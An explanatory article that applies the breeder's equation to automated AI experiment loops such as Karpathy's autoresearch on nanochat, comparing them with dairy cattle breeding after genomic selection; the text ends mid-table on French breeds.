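# What breeding science predicts about gains from automating the AI experiment loop

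## What does the breeder's equation say?

Selective breeding is the practice of choosing which animals or plants will be the parents of the next generation, so that the average of a useful trait, such as milk yield, rises over the years. Breeders have a standard formula for how fast it should rise, which they call the breeder's equation:

gain per year = i × r × σ / L

A candidate is any animal or plant that might become a parent. Selection intensity, i, measures how picky the breeder is when choosing among candidates. Accuracy, r, measures how well the breeder's scores identify the candidates that really are better. Useful variation, σ, is how much the candidates really differ. Cycle length, L, is the time from one round of selection to the next.

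Research on artificial intelligence (AI) follows a similar cycle. Someone proposes a change to a model or the way it learns, runs an experiment, and keeps the change if the result looks good. AI systems increasingly do this work themselves, and they can complete a cycle much faster than people can. It is hard to predict how much that speeds up progress. Breeders have some experience with this problem because they have shortened their own cycles and recorded what followed. Applying that experience to AI is an inference, and it depends on where the equation comes from and when it fails.

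### From R = h²S to a yearly rate

The oldest version of the equation is R = h²S. Suppose a flock of sheep averages 4 kg of wool and the breeder keeps rams and ewes that average 5 kg. The difference, 1 kg, is the selection differential S. The response R is the average of their grown lambs minus the old average of 4 kg. It will be less than 1 kg, because some of the chosen sheep grew more wool thanks to better grass or a mild winter, and their lambs don't inherit those advantages. Heritability, h², is the share of the variance in the trait that comes from gene effects parents pass on. If h² is 0.4, R is 0.4 kg and the lambs should average 4.4 kg.

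Regression turns this into something more general. Each candidate has a true value, which breeders call its breeding value: roughly, how good its offspring can be expected to be. Nobody can see it. The breeder sees a score, and the best straight-line guess from the score is

predicted true value − average true value = b × (score − average score)

where the slope b is the covariance of true value and score divided by the variance of the score. Averaging both sides over the chosen candidates gives gain = b × S. When the score is the animal's own measured trait, b works out to be exactly h², and R = h²S drops out.

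The slope can also be written with a correlation. The covariance equals r × σ × (standard deviation of the score), where r is the correlation between score and true value and σ is the standard deviation of true value. Substituting that in,

gain per round = r × σ × (S / standard deviation of the score) = i × r × σ

because i is simply S measured in standard deviations of the score. Dividing by L turns gain per round into gain per year. This is the route that Bruce Walsh and Michael Lynch take in their textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, and its advantage over R = h²S is that the score can now be anything: a sister's record, an average over many offspring, a prediction from DNA.

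Walsh and Lynch find elements of the equation in Karl Pearson's work of 1903, but they credit the American animal breeder Jay Lush with popularising it in 1937 and think it reasonable to call it the Lush equation. Later authors usually cite Falconer and Mackay's textbook, *Introduction to Quantitative Genetics*, for it. *Statistical methods for the quantitative genetic analysis of high-throughput phenotyping data* (Morota, Jarquin and colleagues, 2019) starts from the textbook's definition of response and derives gain per unit of time in much the same steps. Sources differ on who first divided by L. *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs* (Cobb, Juma and colleagues, 2019) names the plant breeder Eberhart, but livestock breeders had the basic idea by 1944.

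### The four terms

Intensity has no unit. It depends only on the fraction of candidates the breeder keeps, provided the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and equals the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the fraction kept. Cobb and colleagues give these values:

| Fraction kept | i | Gain compared with keeping 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 1.00 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 1.18 |
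| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.52 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.92 |

Increasing the number of candidates a hundredfold while selecting the same number of winners does not quite double the gain, and the returns keep shrinking as the number of candidates grows very large.

Accuracy has no unit either, and cannot exceed 1. For a trait with a heritability of 0.3, the open course text *The Breeder's Equation and Selection Response* gives typical accuracies of about 0.4 from the parents' records alone, 0.55 from one measurement of the animal itself, and 0.85 once 50 offspring have records too. The accuracy of an animal's own measurement is h, the square root of heritability, so better measurement raises accuracy by a smaller proportion than it raises heritability. Cobb and colleagues point out that raising heritability from 0.6 to 0.8 takes many extra field trials but adds only 15% to the gain.

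Breeders often measure a stand-in for the trait they want to improve, such as a drone image of a wheat plot instead of the weighed harvest. Morota and colleagues express the accuracy, r, as the square root of the stand-in's heritability multiplied by the genetic correlation between the stand-in and the target trait. If that correlation is low, r is low even when the stand-in is measured very precisely.

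Useful variation is measured in the trait's unit, such as kilograms of milk, and cycle length is in years, so the result is in kilograms per year.

Take a made-up dairy scheme that keeps the top 10% (i = 1.76), with an accuracy of 0.9, useful variation of 100 units and a cycle of 6 years. The gain is 1.76 × 0.9 × 100 / 6, or about 26 units a year. Doubling σ to 200 doubles this to about 53. Halving L to 3 years does the same. Doubling the number of candidates, with the same number of places to fill, means keeping the top 5%; i rises to 2.06 and the gain to 31, which is less than a fifth more. Doubling r is impossible, since it would have to reach 1.8, and even a perfect score would lift the gain only to 29. (A scheme that began at 0.45 would have had room to double, from 13 units to 26.)

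On paper, cycle length (L) is the most attractive term to change. A breeder can do little to raise σ without bringing in new stock, i grows slowly, and r has a ceiling, while L has no obvious lower limit except biology. Cobb and colleagues call cycle time the cheapest term to change and the most powerful, but they add that a team can move just as quickly in the wrong direction.

But the terms are not independent. Walsh and Lynch compare two ways of choosing sires for a trait with a heritability of 0.25. Judging a sire on his own measurement has an accuracy of 0.5, and the ages of the two parents when the young are born add up to 3 years. Progeny testing, which means judging him by the records of his offspring, raises the total to 4 years but has an accuracy of √(n/(n + 15)) with n offspring. Progeny testing gives more gain per round when n is above 5. It gives more gain per year only when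 n is above 12, and at most 1.5 times as much however large n is. Genomic selection in cattle, which means choosing parents by DNA markers before they have any records, makes the opposite trade, giving up some accuracy for a much shorter cycle.

Improving accuracy can also reduce intensity when the number of measurements is fixed. Suppose a breeder can make 500 measurements and needs 50 parents. Measuring 500 candidates once each means keeping 10% of them, while measuring 100 candidates five times each means keeping half. Walsh and Lynch give the resulting intensities as 1.75 and 0.79. For the noisy trait in one of their examples, five measurements make the score 1.67 times as accurate as one. Multiplying the two effects shows that measuring 100 candidates five times each produces about a quarter less gain than measuring 500 once. With a noisier trait or a smaller loss of intensity, repeated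 measurement could produce the larger gain.

### When parents follow different schedules

The single L in the formula hides a complication that matters a great deal for attempts to speed things up. Fathers and mothers rarely have the same age or go through the same selection. Suppose the average true value of newborn calves rises by g units each year. This year's calves have sires born L_s years ago and dams born L_d years ago. The typical calf in the sires' birth year was g × L_s units worse than today's, but the chosen sires were better than their own birth year by some superiority I_s (their own i × r × σ). The same goes for the dams. Calves take half their inheritance from each side, so for the averages to balance, the parents' combined superiority has to make up exactly for their combined age:

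I_s + I_d = g × (L_s + L_d), and so g = (I_s + I_d) / (L_s + L_d)

The yearly gain is the summed superiority divided by the summed intervals, not the sum of two separate rates. A fast path can't improve faster than a slow one for long, because young sires still have to mate with dams from an older and worse generation.

Dairy breeders usually count four paths (sires of bulls, sires of cows, dams of bulls, dams of cows), following Rendel and Robertson's *Estimation of genetic gain in milk yield by selection* (1950). The paths can be very unequal. *Can Nitrogen Excretion of Dairy Cows Be Reduced by Genetic Selection* (Ariyarathne, Correa-Luna and colleagues, 2021) models a New Zealand progeny-testing scheme in which 90% of cows become mothers of cows, so there is almost no selection on that path, while only 2,100 out of a million candidates become mothers of bulls. The four generation intervals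 are 6.3, 6.6, 4.0 and 4.8 years, a total of 21.7. If nothing else changed, halving the 6.3 years between bulls and their sons would reduce the total to about 18.6 and raise the yearly gain by 17%, while doubling the gain would require halving all four intervals.

The same thing happens in real herds. In the Holstein records of *Ecuadorian Holstein-Friesian cattle paternal lineages*, the sire-to-son interval fell by 46%, from 7.93 years in 1990–2009 to 4.30 years in 2010–2021, while the dam-to-daughter interval fell only from 4.84 years to 4.46. The total of all four paths therefore fell by only 26%. If the superiority of the selected parents is unchanged, that raises gain per year by about 35%, whereas a 46% cut in every path would have raised it by 84%. The change was smaller in Japan's Holsteins. According to *Selection on milk production and conformation traits during the last two decades*,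 one path became about 20% shorter, another did not change, and the average of the four fell from 5.92 years to 5.42.

### Assumptions and critics

The derivation assumes a linear relationship between score and true value. If the relationship is curved, S alone does not determine the response, because two average parents have the same S as one excellent and one poor parent but can have different offspring. The relationship is guaranteed to be linear if scores and true values are jointly normal. The equation also assumes that gene effects are additive, so that the true values of offspring are, on average, midway between those of their parents. When genes work only in particular combinations, reproduction breaks up those combinations and part of the response fades.

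The equation's forecast can also be wrong for more mundane reasons. Chosen parents may not contribute equally to the next generation. In an example from Walsh and Lynch, the best parents happen to leave the fewest young, and accounting for this lowers the forecast from 2.1 units to 1.41. *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes* notes that the equation strictly covers only a single population in which the score is equally reliable for every candidate. It therefore does not strictly apply when a breeder compares candidates from several sources with different track records.

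The equation mainly forecasts the next round of selection. Choosing the top candidates leaves parents who resemble one another more than the population did, which lowers σ immediately, and over several rounds gene frequencies shift as well. The usual workaround is to assume infinitely many genes with infinitely small effects, so that selection hardly changes the frequency of any one of them. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, calls this assumption practical but biologically unrealistic.

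Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, challenges the normality assumption. He proves that response is proportional to S under every selection rule only for special pairs of distributions of true value and luck, and that the constant is h² only if both are normal. True values cannot be observed, so nobody can check this condition directly, and selection pushes them away from normality. In his simulation of a million individuals, the distribution of true values had two peaks, and the ratio of response to S changed as he moved the cut-off, although the heritability of the population he was selecting from stayed the same. He offers a replacement equation that needs no assumption about true values, but it requires selection that favours a target value and falls off in a bell curve on either side, so it does not help a breeder who keeps the top 5%.

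The evidence Hill reviews on how much this matters in practice is mixed. One classic study found good agreement between predicted and observed responses. A later survey found frequent wide gaps, though Hill thinks it allowed too little for sampling error in the predictions and the results. His own group's mouse experiments gave a rather poor fit for feed intake in one line and an excellent fit in another, despite a fourfold change in body fatness. He also points to decades of dairy records in which milk yield rose about as the theory predicts. He takes the pragmatic view that the models are crude but generally work well enough, and that most people who use them do not worry much about the assumptions. That seems right for a few rounds of selection in a large population, but it is much weaker support for a forecast thirty rounds ahead.

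Very little of the algebra is about genes. George Price, who worked out a general mathematics of selection in the 1970s, wrote that it "applies not only to genetical selection but to selection in general". Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, shows how Price split any change in an average into two parts. One part comes from some types leaving more descendants than others, and breeding theory has long used a version of it as its forecast. The other comes from changes in the types themselves from one round to the next, and breeders can mostly ignore it because offspring reliably resemble their parents. Frank also says that the mathematics in its most abstract form does not contain enough information to follow selection through many rounds. A forecast for the tenth round therefore needs separate estimates of what σ and r will be by then.

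## Can an AI experiment loop be described by the same equation?

Computer scientists have used genetic algorithms to breed solutions to problems for decades. These search methods keep a population of candidate solutions, pick the better ones, mix their parts into new solutions and add small random changes. In 1993 Mühlenbein and Schlierkamp-Voosen introduced the breeder genetic algorithm, which selects the top fraction of the population, as a cattle breeder does. They used the breeder's equation to predict how fast the solutions would improve.

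A toy problem shows how the prediction works. Each candidate is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and its value is the number of ones. In a random population the average is 50 and σ is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Counting the ones measures the value exactly, so r is 1. Keeping the top half gives i = 0.8, so the forecast gain for the next round is 0.8 × 1 × 5 = 4 ones. By the time the average reaches 90, σ has fallen to 3 and the gain to 2.4. Reaching all ones therefore takes about 20 rounds, if the mixing is thorough and the population large. If σ were assumed to stay at 5, the forecast would be 13 rounds.

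The equation also describes some newer algorithms, which draw candidates from a bell-shaped distribution around a current best guess and then move its centre towards the better ones. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, proves that with a large sample the centre moves exactly as the many-trait version of the breeder's equation predicts, with the spread of the distribution replacing genetic variance. His proofs do not cover selection by rank or discrete candidates, such as edits to a computer program.

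An AI research agent produces edits to a program, and it usually works on one program instead of a breeding population. Nobody appears to have published a term-by-term mapping of the equation to that case, so any mapping is an inference.

### Autoresearch as a breeding programme

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an independent researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, a small program in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a language model. adlrocha's *Auto-research* describes the routine. A person writes a file of instructions and leaves the agent to run unattended. The agent edits the training program, trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures its bits per byte, which is how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen (lower is better). The agent keeps the edit if the number falls and otherwise restores the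 old version. It tests about twelve edits an hour, and it is not allowed to change the file that prepares the data and does the scoring.

Karpathy also runs nanochat, an open-source project for training small chat models. It keeps a public record for the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 22 tests. Karpathy ran a private version of autoresearch on nanochat's 12-layer model, where a test run also takes nanochat users about five minutes. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. He then put the changes into a 24-layer model. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the time to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

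The 11% may be slightly too low. Karpathy repeated the new run five times and got an average test score of 0.2690, well above the 0.2565 he needed. Judged by that score alone, he could have shortened the training further. But he also wanted the bits per byte to be no worse than in the previous record, and they were only barely better.

The edits were ordinary, and Karpathy did not regard any of them as groundbreaking research. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog account of his post, lists a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention too diffuse, a group of parameters with no regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting), an attention window that was too narrow, and various optimiser and starting-weight settings.

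The mapping to breeding looks like this:

| In breeding | In an AI experiment loop | In autoresearch |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A proposed change | An edit to the training program |
| Score | The result of a proxy experiment, a small and cheap test | Bits per byte of a 12-layer model after a short run |
| True value | The effect of the change at full scale | Training time saved on the 24-layer model |
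| Selection | Keeping or dropping the change | About 20 kept out of 700 |
| Inheritance | Kept changes stay in the program | All later edits build on them |
| Cycle length | Time from one decision to the next | About four minutes |

Candidates can be very different kinds of change. In another run on the autoresearch framework, described in *Beneath the Diff* (2026), the agent changed one optimiser constant from 0.95 to 0.97 at the 14th attempt, replaced a type of layer throughout the model at the 27th, and fed the model longer passages of text at the 39th. The entry for true value is also generous to autoresearch, because a 24-layer nanochat model is still tiny and a leading AI company would care about the effect on a vastly larger one.

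All of this concerns the inner loop, in which an agent tests changes to a training recipe but does not itself improve. Kahn points out that the agent was adjusting the code of a different and much less capable model, so the agent that proposed the 700th edit was the same one that proposed the first, apart from what it had learned from its earlier results. The outer loop trains the next generation of the model that proposes the edits. In that loop, a candidate is a change to the next model's recipe, and L is the time between generations. Inner-loop gains reach the outer loop only when somebody adds the kept edits to the big model's recipe and trains that model, and four-minute tests do not shorten that training.

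### Putting numbers on the terms

Intensity is the easiest term to estimate. Keeping 20 edits out of 700 means keeping 2.9%, and if the scores follow a bell curve, i is 2.29. But the agent compared each edit with the current program instead of ranking all 700 and taking the best 20, so the standard for keeping an edit rose during the run. The bell curve is also doubtful, because an edit that breaks the training can worsen the score far more than any good edit improves it.

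Cycle length depends on which decision marks the end of a cycle. If it is the decision after each test, a cycle takes about four minutes, since 700 tests took two days. If it is the decision to accept a finished batch, a cycle takes about two and a half days, because Karpathy's five confirming runs on the larger model add nine hours if he did them one after another. If it is a new leaderboard record, the cycle is six days, the time between the two records. Even if the tests had taken no time, the confirming runs would still have added to the length of a batch.

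The other two terms are tangled together. Twenty edits that cut training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80 saved about 0.58% each on average. In the equation's terms,

average effect of a kept edit = m + i × r × σ

where m is the average effect of every edit the agent tried. Breeders can leave m out because they measure gain from the average candidate. A research team measures gain from the program it already has, and a typical edit to a well-tuned program probably makes it worse. If the average edit did nothing, r × σ works out at 0.25% of training time. If it cost 1%, r × σ is 0.69%. The leaderboard gives only the combined effect of the 20 kept edits on the larger model, so nobody can separate r from σ with it. That would take a trial of a random sample of the edits, including rejected ones, at the larger size.

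Suppose, though these are strong assumptions, that scores follow a bell curve, that each score is the true effect plus random noise, and that the agent kept every edit that beat the current program. Only 2.9% of edits did, so the average edit must score 1.9 standard deviations below the current program. The kept edits score, on average, 2.29 standard deviations above the average edit, but by the regression argument only a fraction r² of that advantage is real. They are therefore better than the current program, on average, only if 2.29 × r² exceeds 1.9, which requires an accuracy r above 0.91. The kept edits did help, so either accuracy was remarkably high or, more plausibly, the bell curve is wrong and a handful of edits were much better than the rest.

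There is some direct evidence on noise. An overnight session that adlrocha describes improved bits per byte by 2.8%, but some gains from one session failed to appear in the next. The GPT-2 test score is noisier than bits per byte. When Karpathy ran the previous record's recipe seven times unchanged, the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three of the seven missed the GPT-2 mark. This is a good reason to select on bits per byte, but these results don't show how well a 12-layer model predicts a larger one, which is the other half of accuracy.

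At least one paper has already applied heritability to AI experiment loops. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies loops in which large language models (LLMs) improve a system by repeated selection, and finds that the measured gains overstate the real progress. It corrects for this as a breeder would, by using the logs to estimate h², the share of a candidate's apparent advantage that is real, and multiplying each accepted gain by it. Across 151 runs, this removed most of the average overstatement. Within a given setting, it still left errors of between −8.5 and +5.8 points, because all the candidates were scored on the same small set of test items and their scores shared that set's peculiarities. Scoring only the first and latest versions on 64 fresh items worked better, reducing the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7 while using a tenth of the evaluation budget.

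The value of σ depends on the particular set of candidates being tested. Shortly before the autoresearch run, a single change of training dataset, suggested by a contributor, cut nanochat's record by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The public version of autoresearch would not let its agent try that kind of change. In a similar speed contest, the company Prime Intellect let agents work on the optimiser, schedules, starting weights and some other settings. After about 10,000 runs, the best agent needed 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Using σ from one of these cases to forecast gains in the other would give a badly wrong answer.

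### Kept changes add up

A calf gets half its inheritance from each parent, so a bull worth 10 units more than his contemporaries, mated to average cows, has calves worth 5 more. If a breeder picks 20 excellent bulls and 20 equally excellent cows, the calves are about as good as the average of the 40 parents and don't combine all their advantages.

A program can. Each edit the agent keeps stays in the file whole, and the next one goes on top. Treat the two-day session as one round of selection, and the equation applied literally forecasts a gain of 0.58%, the average of the kept edits. The real gain was about twenty times that, because there were twenty of them. On this point the breeder's equation forecasts far too little, and it needs a different form:

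gain per unit of time = share kept × (m + i × r × σ) / L

where L is now the time for one test. For autoresearch, 2.9% of 0.58% is about 0.016% per test, and 700 tests bring back the 11%. (This only checks the arithmetic, since the 0.58% came from the total in the first place.)

Under the new form, a team that tests twice as many edits against the same bar keeps twice as many and doubles its gain, provided that the extra edits are as good as the first ones and their effects still add up. For a breeder, doubling the number of candidates for the same number of places raises the gain by less than a fifth. Tightening the cut-off gives a breeder better parents, but it makes a team discard small improvements it could have had in addition to the large ones. A sensible bar for the team is the point at which an edit becomes more likely to help than to hurt at full scale.

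Copying also has disadvantages. If the agent keeps a bad edit by mistake, the next round inherits all of the damage, whereas mating would have diluted it. Mating also reshuffles genes, so calves of the same two parents differ and the breeder can select among them. Copies of a program are identical, so all the useful variation in the next round has to come from new proposals. A forecast that carries σ forward as if copying regenerated that variation will be too high.

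### Agents design their candidates

Mutations arise regardless of what the herd needs, whereas an agent reads the code, remembers what failed and can look up what other researchers have tried. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that receive the measured result of every trial, including crashes, before proposing the next. In one run on nanochat's 12-layer model, an agent traced a bottleneck to the software that computes attention, which random edits would not find quickly.

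Design mostly acts on m and σ. Better proposals make the average edit less harmful and the best ones more valuable, so an equation fitted to random edits underestimates the gains. Kahn reports that critics saw autoresearch as a repeat of AutoML, an older family of methods that tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Karpathy replied that one of those methods, neural architecture search, was "totally useless by comparison", though he was judging his own project. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that the choice of candidates matters. It pairs the LLM with a statistical model, fitted to past results, that predicts how good an untested edit will be and how uncertain that prediction is. On the autoresearch task, with the same type of chip and the same starting point, the combination reduced bits per byte 2.4 times as much as the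 LLM alone.

Because the agent learns from past results, the rounds are also not independent draws from one distribution. While the agent is learning, an equation fitted to its early tests will underestimate later gains. If the agent keeps returning to the same few ideas, 700 edits may amount to far fewer distinct candidates, and the equation will overestimate the gains. Breeders can overestimate gains in a similar way when most of their bulls are half-brothers.

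### Some changes interact

The adapted equation adds up the effects of kept edits, and this seems to have worked in Karpathy's run. gu-log reports that the improvements were additive and transferred to the larger model. It helps that the agent tests each edit on top of all the earlier ones, so the measured effect already includes any interaction with them. It also helps that the combination then stays intact, whereas mating separates genes that work well only together. A breeder's forecast counts only the additive part of a gene's effect, so it would be too low for edits made in sequence like this.

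Edits that several agents find separately, however, may repair the same weakness. In that case, the second edit adds little once the first is in place, and a forecast that sums their separate effects is too high. This will matter more if Karpathy's plan for "a research community" of agents working in parallel becomes standard practice. Somebody will also have to test the merged program, and the time this takes counts toward L.

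Many settings also have a best value, and gains shrink as you approach it. In the simplest case Ridenhour works through, quality falls with the square of the distance from the best value. Each round then changes the population's distance from x to (1 − pa) × x, where p is the genetic variance and a measures how sharply the peak curves. If pa is 0.5, the distance halves every round. If it is 1.7, the population lands on the far side of the peak but somewhat closer, and above 2 each step ends further away than it began. More variation is therefore not always better near a peak, but too little is also a problem. In another of his examples, the variance in one direction shrinks with the square of the number of rounds, and the population stops halfway to the peak. An agent that tests every edit before keeping it will not move away from the peak as measured by its own score, because it rejects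 the steps that overshoot. But it still uses tests on those steps, and a straight-line forecast from its early gains will be too high.

For a forecaster, the most worrying interaction is between an edit and the size of the model. In the overnight session that adlrocha describes, the most valuable edit halved the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that the old batch size suited a 12-layer model but was too small for nanochat's 26-layer model, and doubling it was the main change behind a new record. An agent that chose batch sizes in short runs of a small model and copied them directly to the large one would have moved the batch size in the wrong direction, even though its very precise score on the small model had improved. Karpathy replaced the fixed number with a formula that sets the batch size from the model's depth,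 and nanochat now accepts only changes that work at every depth.

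## What happened when cattle breeders halved the cycle?

Dairy cattle are the best-documented case of breeders sharply reducing L in a large population that already had good records. From about 2009, breeders in North America and Europe stopped waiting for a bull's daughters to give milk before they bred sons from him. Within a decade, the parents of new bulls were at most about half as old as before. Yearly gain roughly doubled in several countries, but how much of that came from the shorter cycle is less clear than is usually suggested.

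### Why the old test took five years

Bulls give no milk, so breeders judged them by their daughters. A February draft of *Strategy for Applying Genome-Wide Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Schaeffer, 2006) sets out the Canadian timetable. Breeders mate elite cows in month 0, and the bull calves are born in month 9. The bulls are old enough for test matings in month 21. Their daughters are born in month 30, become pregnant in month 45, and calve and start giving milk in month 54. In month 64 the daughters finish their first lactation, and the breeding company keeps or culls each bull.

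Three pregnancies account for 27 of the 64 months, growing up for another 27, and milking for the remaining 10. Faster computers or better statistics could not have shortened any of these steps. Even a company that bred from the bull the same day would have waited nine more months for his sons, and he would by then have been more than five years old. Companies were also reluctant to rely on a bull too early, and in the United States the fathers of bulls averaged about 7 years old.

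Testing was also expensive, and Schaeffer puts the cost at 50,000 Canadian dollars per bull. If a company tested 500 bulls a year and returned 20 to service, each bull returned to service cost 1.25 million Canadian dollars. The Agricultural Research Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture, estimated in 2006 that American companies spent about $30 million a year testing 1,200 Holstein bulls, and that a DNA-based method might cost around $500 per bull.

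Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard had proposed that method in 2001. Breeders collect DNA from thousands of animals that already have reliable records. They read it at thousands of markers, which are places where cattle commonly differ by a single DNA letter. A statistical model then estimates how much each marker variant adds to or subtracts from the trait. To score a newborn calf, breeders read its markers and add up the estimates. The United States published its first official scores of this kind in January 2009.

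Before that, breeders could score a newborn calf only by its pedigree, which gives full brothers the same score even though each inherits a different half of each parent's genes. With markers, breeders could tell which half each calf had inherited. Canadian Dairy Network's *Average Gain in LPI and Pro$ Reliability Due to Genomics* (2016) reports that reliability for young Holsteins rose from 36–41% to 69–74%. Reliability is accuracy squared, so accuracy rose from about 0.6 to about 0.85. Bulls with daughters had a reliability of 88%, or an accuracy of 0.94. By selecting bulls before they had daughters, breeders lost about a tenth of their accuracy but avoided the wait.

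Breeders could halve the cycle only because they had run the slow test for decades. Cole points out in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* that the early adopters estimated the marker effects from their long milk records and banks of frozen semen from proven bulls. Breeders also have to keep collecting records, because the markers gradually lose their link to the genes that matter. By analogy, an AI lab would need an archive of changes it had tried both in small runs and at full scale, so that it could learn to predict full-scale results from small runs.

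### The forecast

Schaeffer's draft predicted that gain would rise from 0.195 to 0.758 genetic standard deviations a year, or 3.9 times. Almost all of the increase came from shorter generation intervals (L), whose sum over the four paths fell from 24 years to 6. Selecting on DNA lowered accuracy (r) for sires of bulls from 0.99 to 0.75 and raised it for dams of bulls from 0.60 to 0.75. The sum of i × r over the four paths hardly changed, going from 4.68 to 4.55.

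The six-year figure was too optimistic because the draft set three of the intervals at one year, and a bull that mates at one year old is 21 months old when his calves are born. Adding nine months to each of those three intervals lowers the forecast to about 2.8 times. *Strategy for applying genome-wide selection in dairy cattle* forecast a doubling when it appeared in a journal in August 2006.

A later simulation separates the two benefits of DNA scores. Schaeffer (2008), in *Bull Selection Strategies Using Genomic Estimated Breeding Values*, modelled a population of a million cows in which progeny testing gained 0.26 standard deviations a year. When breeders used DNA only to choose which young bulls to test, and still waited for the daughters, the gain rose to 0.34. When they bred from the best yearlings straight away, it rose to about 0.50. So about a third of the improvement came from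 choosing better and two-thirds from not waiting. Doubling the accuracy of the DNA score from 0.4 to 0.8 raised the 0.50 only to 0.55, much less than an equation in which gain is proportional to accuracy would predict.

### What happened in the United States

The breeding cycle shortened quickly. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, found that the average age of bulls' fathers fell from about 7 years to less than 2.5, and that of their mothers from about 4 years to nearly 2.5. Yearly gains in milk, fat and protein yield rose by 50–100%.

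American breeders combine the traits they select for into an index called net merit, which estimates in dollars how much an animal's genes add to lifetime profit. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports that the net merit of newly marketed Holstein bulls rose by $13 a year from 2000 to 2004, $40 a year from 2005 to 2009 and $85 a year from 2011 on. Later evaluations mostly show that the rate of gain about doubled. Cole reported in 2025 that the rate had almost doubled for protein and risen by about half for fat, and he regards Schaeffer's published forecast as confirmed. Milk SA's *Changes in genetic trends in US dairy cattle*, a summary of a 2023 study, gives increases of up to 192% for Holsteins and Jerseys.

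Wiggans and Carrillo credit the doubling mainly to halving the generation interval. But gain had already tripled, from $13 to $40, before genomic selection could have had much effect, and the interval had hardly changed in that time. Something else was raising the rate, and it may have continued to do so after 2009.

The four-path formula makes it possible to check how much the interval contributed. Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit*, list the superiority and age of Holstein parents on each path. Adding up the paths and dividing gives:

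| Birth years of offspring | Summed superiority of parents | Summed ages of parents | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | $576 | 21.6 years | $27 |
| 2006–2010 | $845 | 21.0 years | $40 |
| 2011–2016 | $1,290 | 14.9 years | $87 |

The first rise came almost entirely from better parents. In the second, gain rose by a factor of 2.15. Better parents contributed a factor of 1.53 and younger parents a factor of 1.41, so the shorter cycle explains a little less than half of the doubling. Sires of bulls had become much younger (6.6 years to 3.1), but dams of cows had not (3.7 to 3.5), so the total of the parents' ages fell by only 29%.

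DNA testing probably also caused part of the increase in superiority. eXtension's *Genomic Selection Has Changed Dairy Sire Selection* describes companies screening tens of thousands of bulls, where progeny testing had limited them to a few thousand. The new test therefore increased selection intensity (i) as well as shortening the generation interval (L), and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects.

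Later data suggest a larger contribution from the shorter cycle. The generation intervals in *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle* (Guinan, 2021) add up to 21.8 years before genomic selection and 11.4 after it, a factor of 1.9. *The Effect of Genomics*, from CDCB, the council that runs the US evaluations, reports a gain of $40.33 a year in 2005–2010 and $79.20 in 2016–2020, a factor of 1.96. On these figures, the shorter cycle would account for nearly all of the increase in annual gain. But the two calculations use different animals and different versions of net merit, and Guinan notes that the four-path formula assumes a closed herd, which commercial dairy herds are not. The shorter cycle could plausibly account for anywhere from a bit under half to almost all of the increase.

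The tripling before 2009 is also hard to interpret, because net merit has changed over the years to put less weight on yield and more on health and fertility. If evaluators apply a recent version to a bull that breeders chose in 2001 mainly for his daughters' milk, he scores worse than he would have at the time, and early progress looks slower than it was. *Benchmarking Genetic Progress Across Dairy Industries* (Savoia, Stachowicz and Amer, 2022) warns about this problem. It puts the gain for US Holstein cows at 9% of a standard deviation a year in 2001–2005, 12% in 2006–2010, 24% in 2011–2015 and 32% in 2016–2020. By that measure, the annual gain rose by only a third between the first two periods. However, cows inherit a bull's improvement some years after he enters service, so some of the bulls' progress before 2009 would have reached the cows after 2010 and looked like an effect of genomic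 selection.

If the early rise was real and would have continued, genomic selection had a smaller effect than the doubling suggests. Another increase of $27 would have brought the rate to $67 without any DNA testing, so genomic selection would account for $18 of the last $45 increase. This extrapolates from only two points and should not be taken as an estimate, but it is consistent with the raw figures.

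Other countries provide a rough control group. Across the nine countries that Savoia and colleagues compare, average gain in the four periods was 8%, 10%, 18% and 24% of a standard deviation a year, so most of the rise came after genomic selection arrived. In New Zealand, which relied mostly on its own bulls, gain went from 8% to 7% and then 10%, and one anonymous country also stayed flat. This is fairly good evidence that genomic selection, together with the changes it brought, caused much of the increase elsewhere. The figures for the last period are less reliable because predictions for animals without records of their own tend to be too high.

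Nearly all these figures are predicted breeding values from the same systems that breeders use to select, which leaves open whether the improvement is real. Cole cites a 2024 check against the records of genotyped heifers, which found that realised gains may sometimes exceed predicted gains. He also estimates that genetics has accounted for 67% of the rise in protein production per cow since 2009, compared with 60% over the full 55 years.

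### France gained less than the shorter cycle promised

Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, compared bulls of three French breeds born in 2005–2010, under progeny testing, with bulls born in 2012–2015, under genomic selection. Dividing the rise in yearly gain by the reduction in L shows what happened to the other three terms together:

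| Breed | Parents' age divided by | Yearly gain multiplied by | i × r × σ compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 1.7 | 1.50 | 0.88 |
| Normande | 1.9 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Holstein | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

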